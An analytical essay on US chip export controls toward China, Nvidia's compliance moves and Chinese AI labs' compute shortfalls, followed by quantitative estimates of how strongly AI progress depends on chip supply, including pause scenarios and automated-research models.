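Companies that get permission to buy chips may still be unable to use them soon. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that ByteDance and Tencent received H200s after Beijing loosened its own block on imports. But most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power for them.

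### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that US export controls barred them from buying. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014. For example, a ByteDance subsidiary used more than 2,000 B200s at a Norwegian data center run by the British neocloud Nscale. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that this customer supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

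The Russian site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts Chinese companies' remote access to foreign compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about equal to the compute that all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

BIS (2026) says its new rule is meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the controls on shipments. The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts:

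- An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.
- Advanced chips need a license to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or user is a qualifying company with US headquarters.
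- Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, so ByteDance's Norwegian cluster was about six times too large. The limit equals only 86 Rubins, just over one cabinet. At 30% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need about 71 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that training Grok 4 took. A Chinese developer could still answer users' requests from small, unconnected sites, but it couldn't train a frontier model at any one of them.

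### What Nvidia did about it

The license requirement depends on what the exporter knows, so Nvidia and its partners have a strong reason to avoid questionable customers altogether. Nvidia had begun doing this before the rule appeared. In early November it reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*), a requirement Nscale wouldn't have met in 2025.

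A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) carries a Reuters account of a Financial Times report based on three unnamed people. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told buyers that Nvidia wouldn't let their orders ship. It was unclear whether the halt would end once the companies worked out how to comply.

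The rule requires licenses for some of these shipments rather than banning them, and Nvidia seems to have stopped more than it had to while it worked out which ones needed a license. That makes sense when demand exceeds supply, because Nvidia can sell a server it holds back to someone else but can't easily undo an export violation. Most of the harm falls on a local cloud company in Malaysia. The exemption also gives Microsoft or Oracle an advantage over that company, since either can bring the same chips into the country without a license.

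### Moonshot's release schedule

The clearest reported effect on AI development is a possible delay at Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027.

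The information comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and it is a worst-case forecast. It is plausible, though. Moonshot was short of compute even before the rule, and paused new subscriptions to Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity (Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Cornelißen cites The Information's report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing K3. If the interval depends only on how long Moonshot's chips take to do the necessary work, a doubling implies that about half of its development compute is overseas.

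Moonshot has looked for other sources of chips, reportedly including European neoclouds (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*), but the new rule applies in Europe too. Bloomberg reported on documents that show Moonshot renting 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight GPUs per server, 32 servers would hold 256 chips, or about 640 H100e, far too few to replace a large overseas cluster.

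Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. This delay is weaker evidence that chip shortages slow developers down. One of The Business Times' sources blamed it partly on American developers' better defenses against distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. The chip rule could push the release into 2027, but Z.AI was already behind schedule before the rule came.

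### Putting domestic buyers first

Export controls keep chips from certain buyers, and governments have also considered rules that would give domestic buyers priority. The GAIN AI Act, which American senators proposed in 2025, would have made chip suppliers offer restricted chips to US customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill that October, but Congress left it out of the final law in December. Nvidia opposed the bill and said the company never deprived American customers to serve others.

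A similar idea survived in the licensing rules. The conditions BIS set for H200 exports in January 2026 required exporters to show that the US had enough supply, and capped shipments of a chip to China at half the volume sold to American customers. A later bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would instead let Congress block individual chip sales to China, as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026.

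The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have gone much further. It assigned many countries a fixed allocation of total processing performance (TPP), according to a BIS page on the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

A domestic-priority law changes little when American buyers can already get the chips they want. It would matter more in a shortage, but the largest cloud companies would probably benefit most, since they could buy whatever suppliers offered. Startups and universities would gain only if the law reserved chips for them.

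Governments direct chips more directly through public compute programs. In the US, the National AI Research Resource pilot gives researchers time on computers from federal agencies and companies. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. That is a lot for university researchers, but OpenAI had about 320 times as much compute at the end of 2025. The EU has planned "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. These programs get their chips from the same limited supply as everyone else, unless their orders lead manufacturers to expand production.

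### Diverting chips or making fewer

Chips that one buyer can't get usually go to another. After the November rule, data center operators in Asia began asking American companies to rent capacity in place of Chinese customers, according to The Business Times. The rent for a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. The rule may explain only part of that drop, because the whole rental market was loosening. If Chinese developers lose 1 million H100e of compute and other developers take it over, the world's total compute stays the same.

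Allowing sales to China can even reduce the world's compute when memory is scarce. Suppose Nvidia makes 100,000 H200s for Chinese customers. Each needs 141 GB of HBM, so together they use 14.1 million GB. The same memory would be enough for about 73,000 Blackwells:

100,000 H200s = 100,000 H100e

73,000 Blackwells × 2.5 = about 183,000 H100e

China gains 100,000 H100 equivalents, but buyers elsewhere lose 183,000. Those buyers would lose less if Nvidia had already made the H200s, or if something other than memory limited its output.

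A ban reduces the number of useful chips if the supplier can't sell them elsewhere. After the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders, because few customers outside China wanted such a slow chip. Chips also sit unused while a supplier holds them back, as in Southeast Asia. Both losses are temporary, since factories can switch to other products and suppliers can sell the held servers to new buyers.

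### Slowing AI through chip supply

Export controls change who gets ahead. Slowing AI everywhere would require making fewer chips or restricting how developers use them. The best-known recent proposals restrict use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes four options from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, with all compute serving customers
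- minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research, such as 70% and 25%
- a delay, for example nine months, before developers can use a new model for AI research
- a limit on the risk of catastrophe that each company may cause per month, such as 1%

An old objection to such pauses is that they create an "overhang", in which chips pile up while developers wait and AI then advances suddenly when the pause ends, leaving society less time to adjust. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a version of this argument to support developing advanced AI sooner.

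Gan's model makes it possible to estimate how large the jump would be. In it, a developer's compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The developer therefore has to complete a fixed amount of research:

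research needed = sum over 18 months of √(compute, relative to the start) ≈ 31.7

The table applies these assumptions to different kinds of one-year pause:

| What happens in the first year | Months to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18.0 | None |
| Suppliers store all new chips, then release them at once | 19.8 | 1.8 months |
| Chips keep arriving, but developers stop capability research | 23.2 | 5.2 months |
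| Factories make no new chips, but research continues | 25.1 | 7.1 months |
| No new chips and no capability research | 30.0 | 12.0 months |

The objection is strongest against storing chips. In the second row, the developer's compute quadruples overnight, and a year of restrictions delays the result by less than two months. In practice, the increase would be slower, because cloud companies would need months to install the chips. The objection is weaker against stopping research while chips keep arriving, but the developer still restarts with four times the compute and recovers more than half of the lost time.

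If factories don't make the chips, no stockpile forms. The fourth row assumes that after the pause, supply resumes growing from where it stopped. But chip designers would probably keep working during the pause, so the first chips made after it could be much faster than the last ones made before it. Factory owners could also keep adding equipment, so supply might grow unusually fast for a while. A government could reduce the jump by raising the production limit gradually.

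Gan proposes a different approach to pauses that restrict chip use. A developer could first put all its compute into safety research, even the compute that normally serves customers, and then follow its original path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so the developer needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and can use the rest for safety or customers. The extra chips cause a jump in capabilities only if the rules let the developer use all of them to speed up capability research. In Gan's main scenario, putting all the remaining compute into safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers get no service for the first two years. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

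A country that stopped AI development alone could also lose its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up. A limit on chip production could slow both countries, since TSMC makes nearly all advanced accelerators, but it wouldn't cover Huawei's separate supply chain. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that this supply chain had only about 5% of Nvidia's production capacity in 2025, though a long limit would give China more time to expand it. A long limit would also be extremely expensive for Nvidia, which has promised suppliers $390 billion.

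Governments could instead require chips that can prove how developers use them. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose adding a secure processor that checks whether a developer keeps to agreed limits. They estimate that building it into all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The rules would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years to cover frontier AI. Rapid growth in supply would help by reducing the older chips' share of the total. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips without the processor fall to 16% of the total after two years, compared with 44% if it grows 1.5-fold. Limiting chip production now would therefore slow the replacement of chips that regulators can't monitor.

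## How much the pace of AI progress depends on chip supply

Gan's estimates of what a pause would achieve assume that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. Any claim about how chip supply affects AI progress needs an assumption like this, because chips improve models indirectly, when developers use them to train larger models and find better methods. Researchers disagree about how much larger models and better methods have each contributed, and about whether finding better methods depends on having more chips.

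### From compute to capability

Training compute is the number of operations in the run that produces a model. Research compute is what a developer spends on experiments beforehand. Algorithmic efficiency measures the quality of the methods: if it triples, a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the training compute. Multiplying the two gives what researchers call effective compute:

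effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If training compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows 15-fold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates of growth in training compute, staff and research compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though data since 2024 are scarce. Staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Research compute has no good public data series, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that it triples each year, roughly in line with chip supply. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, but its research compute grew more slowly because a smaller share of the total went to research and development than in 2024.

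Longer training runs, rather than more chips, have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects that growth to stop around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Developers would then need even more chips per run to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

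Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, mainly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gets 1.6-fold by holding data and model size fixed, which leaves out gains from better data. Several well-known estimates fall between about three- and fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues also cite a tenfold estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which covers all of a model's training, including the stages after the main run. The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracks the least compute needed to reach each level of capability, so it measures how fast the compute needed to catch up falls, not how fast the leaders advance.

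Two studies tried to split the progress of the best models between compute and methods, and they got quite different answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 gets 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Meta had trained several Llama models of different sizes with the same methods, so the researchers could use them to measure the effect of compute alone. It came to 0.168 units for each 2.7-fold increase (a factor of e). If training compute grows fivefold a year, the split is:

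compute: 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27 units a year

algorithms: about 0.30 units a year

By this estimate, compute accounts for about half of the progress. But the result depends heavily on the choice of Llama family, and algorithms could account for 0.1 to 0.5 units.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a much larger role. They analyzed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and concluded that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They estimated how a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, depends on its training compute, its release date and its developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Methods shared across the industry improved enough to replace 7.5-fold more compute, while the top model's compute grew about 5,000-fold:

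scaling: 0.79 × log₁₀ 5,000 ≈ 2.9

shared methods: 0.79 × log₁₀ 7.5 ≈ 0.7

The 5,000-fold growth estimate is probably too high. The comparison starts from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although GPT-4 was better and already out, and ends with GPT-4.5, whose size OpenAI never disclosed. Even if the frontier's compute grew only 100-fold, scaling would still contribute more than twice as much as shared methods. The data also end just as reasoning models were taking over, which is a more serious problem. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scores higher than GPT-4.5. An even split therefore seems a better guide to recent progress than 80% to 90%, though both studies treat algorithmic progress as separate from compute.

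### Do better algorithms need more chips?

Some methods save far more compute in large models than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute, and the fraction was about the same at every size they tested. But the savings from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers grew with model size. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

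The researchers extended this trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that the switch to transformers saved a factor of 352 at that scale. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data saved another factor of 3.7. All the innovations together saved a factor of 3,360, so these two account for most of it:

ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

At very small compute scales, total algorithmic progress could be only 20-fold. Developers with few chips have therefore gained much less from the same published ideas. If compute stops growing, measured algorithmic progress should also slow.

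The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extends the trend to runs about a million times as large. The study also covers only the period before reasoning models and doesn't test the effect of better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason to expect a milder slowdown. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they knew their compute would keep growing. If it stopped growing, they could look for methods that suit the chips they have.

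Developing a method can take far less compute than benefiting from it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s. Among the innovations that took significant resources, compute requirements doubled every year, which is slower than the world's compute has grown. This is good evidence that a chip shortage wouldn't stop algorithmic research. But counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the most valuable ideas may show little benefit when tested on eight chips.

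### What a compute slowdown would do

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) work out what follows if algorithms depend on compute. They measure capability by "time horizon", a metric from the research nonprofit METR. A model with a time horizon of one hour at 50% reliability completes half of the software tasks that take a person an hour.

In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only as research compute grows. Slower growth in compute therefore reduces both sources of progress, and the result is a simple proportion:

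future growth of time horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of time horizon ÷ past growth of compute)

From 2018 to 2025, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew at nearly the same rate as the company's compute. Time horizon doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, time horizon would double about every nine months instead.

The researchers then applied OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. On that forecast, models that can do month-long tasks at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay at 80% reliability would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

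The result changes little if researchers' labor also contributes to algorithmic progress. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns change it much more. If each increase in compute helps a little less than the one before, AI becomes able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

These dates are probably too late, because OpenAI has expanded its plans since 2025 and capabilities have grown faster since 2024 than the long-run trend the forecast uses. The model also assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more chips. It implies that a slowdown in compute growth delays AI by years only if the slowdown lasts for years, and this conclusion should hold up better than the dates.

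### Comparing developers with more and fewer chips

The H100 surge of 2023 looks like a natural test of whether more chips speed up progress. OpenAI trained GPT-4 without H100s, finishing before they went on sale. If the new chips took about a year to lead to better models, progress should have sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues find that frontier capability grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024, at 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35.

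But they link the acceleration to reasoning models, which account for every advance in the frontier after October 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in compute for the main training run would have. Reasoning models also use much more compute to answer each question, so without the surge developers could have offered them to far fewer people. The new method and the new chips arrived too close together to separate their effects. The acceleration is also uncertain, because the detection method wrongly found one in 38% of simulations that had no acceleration.

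Anthropic appears to be a counterexample to the importance of chips. It ended 2025 with about 68% of OpenAI's compute, yet Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A gap of this size should cost surprisingly little, however. On Ho and colleagues' scale, training with 68% of the compute lowers a model's score by:

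0.168 × ln(1 ÷ 0.68) ≈ 0.065 units

The frontier moves that far in about six weeks. If algorithmic progress also depends on compute, and compute grows fourfold a year, the disadvantage is a little over three months. Better methods or a well-timed release can make up for that. Anthropic also narrowed the gap during 2026, because its compute spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI also has to use part of its larger compute total to serve around a billion users.

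Chinese developers have worked with much larger handicaps and still made strong models. MIRI's estimates help explain how. If the compute needed to match a given model falls 16-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match it after:

12 months × ln 10 ÷ ln 16 ≈ 10 months

At 60-fold a year, it takes about seven months. At threefold, it takes more than two years.

Part of this fast catch-up comes from distillation. Some of the computation behind a distilled model ran on the leader's chips, so the follower's training compute understates the total used to create the model. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress.

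Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying is unlikely to close a tenfold gap in compute. Even a developer that understood a rival's new method at once would need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader kept advancing. Followers also need to run experiments, though in theory they should need fewer than leaders and so devote more of their R&D compute to final training runs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't. The Chinese models show that a developer with few chips can stay fairly close behind, but not that it could take the lead. Moonshot expects the time between its releases to double if it loses its overseas chips, which also suggests that followers need a good deal of compute.

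### Are chips the binding constraint?

The argument that AI progress depends on chip supply is that developers need compute at every stage, to train models, test ideas for improving the next ones, and increasingly run the AI agents that write the code. The most valuable known innovations save the most compute in the largest runs. Developers also act as if chips are their scarcest resource. For example, Anthropic rented short-term capacity in 2026 at what may have been a 50% premium, even though this contributed to an operating loss.

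An input's share of spending is a rough measure of how much it matters. If a developer divides its budget sensibly, a 1% increase in an input that takes up a third of the budget produces about a third of a percent more output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute made up the other two thirds, 10% more compute would add about 6.6% to a developer's research effort, and 10% more staff would add about 3.2%. On these figures, chips matter about twice as much as talent, but they are far from the only input that matters.

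Models can differ widely even with the same compute, which supports the case that algorithms drive progress. Mertens and colleagues found that within a single company, some models used compute 41 times as efficiently as others, even after accounting for release dates. They also found lasting differences between companies, which explained 14% to 18% of the variation in performance. Luck or specialization may account for part of this, but a factor of 41 equals about four years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Reasoning models also improved capabilities more than GPT-4.5's enormous training run did.

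Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better data, and the AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of it is. If so, developers may depend more on good training tasks than on extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the text for the main training run gives only a one-time gain, but that AI could help produce the data used in later stages of training. Producing data with AI also takes chips, so developers would still depend on compute.

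Power and funding limit how many chips developers can use. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Chips meant for a canceled site can't be used until another site has room. Funding is a less immediate limit. In May 2026 Epoch AI put AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, and noted that it was consuming most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. If investors stopped increasing this spending, more chip factories would mainly lower chip prices.

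The tightest constraint therefore depends on the time period. In 2026, shortages of memory and packaging held back developers who had money, ideas and often buildings. Over five years or more, funding looks like the tighter limit, because suppliers can build more factories but spending can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

### Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

AI progress would depend much less on chip supply if AI systems could do AI research well enough that more research could substitute for more chips. In a "software-only intelligence explosion", AI systems find better algorithms, which make those systems more capable or let more of them run on the same chips. These systems then find still better algorithms, and the cycle repeats.

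Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, σ. If σ is above 1, careful thinking can replace experiments. If it is below 1, researchers eventually run out of chips to test their ideas, and more researchers add almost nothing. Their formula for research effort, with equal weights on the two inputs, is:

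effort = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labor^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Suppose AI multiplies research labor by 100 while compute stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 0 | No increase |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their ratio of compute to staff as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they measured research compute in operations, they estimated σ at 2.58. But experiments need more compute as models grow. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two estimates have opposite implications for how much progress depends on chip supply, and the data are too limited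 to show which is right. There were only 27 yearly observations, and the researchers had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. If that ratio changed over time, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

Tasks that only people can do would set another limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research that a fixed human staff could achieve with unlimited effective compute:

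maximum research capacity = human capacity ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ is how easily one task can substitute for another. If σ is 0.5, automating half of the tasks raises capacity at most fourfold, but automating 90% could raise it 100-fold, so the last few tasks that AI can't do have a large effect on capacity.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much better models would have to boost AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Historically, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at about the same rate, and a 1% gain in efficiency has raised the index by about 0.065 points. If a model that is one point better raises research effort by 15%, efficiency also rises by about 15%, which adds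 about another point (15 × 0.065 ≈ 1), so the process can sustain itself.

The measured effect is weaker. Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, after roughly 16 points of progress since early 2025:

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 9% per point

The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions. But the 9% figure is an average over a period in which early models barely helped. If the whole gain came from the last nine points, it would be about 15% per point, which is at the threshold. Newer models may have passed it, and other evidence suggests a higher figure. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

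A temporary speedup in research seems much more likely than an unlimited explosion. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two parts that each use half the compute. If AI can improve only one part, even a perfect improvement just doubles overall efficiency.

Chips would still matter during such an acceleration, because the AI systems that do research run on them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. With 10% fewer chips, a company has to run fewer of these systems, fewer experiments or both.

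### What losing 10% of compute would cost

Suppose a developer's compute is permanently 10% lower than it would have been but keeps growing at the same rate. The delay depends on how progress responds to compute:

| Assumption | Working | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| All progress depends on compute, which grows 2.5-fold a year | 12 × ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln 2.5 | 1.4 months |
| The same, but compute grows fourfold a year | 12 × ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln 4 | 0.9 months |
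| Compute grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of chips | 12 × ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ (ln 2.5 + ln 3) | 0.6 months |
| Research speed grows with the square root of compute, which doubles every six months (Gan) | An 18-month project takes 18.6 months | 0.6 months |

In the first two rows, the delay is the time compute takes to grow back by 11%. Running fewer experiments takes a while to slow algorithmic progress, so the full delay appears gradually. In the third row, algorithms improve on schedule, which makes up for part of the missing compute.

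A developer's own choices can make the loss larger. If it uses half of its compute to serve customers and refuses to cut that half, research and training lose 20%, not 10%. Under the first assumption, the delay roughly doubles:

12 × ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.9 months

A one-time loss of compute delays progress by weeks or a few months, because compute grows so fast. If the growth rate falls by 10%, the delay keeps getting longer. Assuming all progress depends on compute, five years of progress would then take 5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 5.6 years, a delay of nearly seven months, and ten years of progress would arrive more than a year late.
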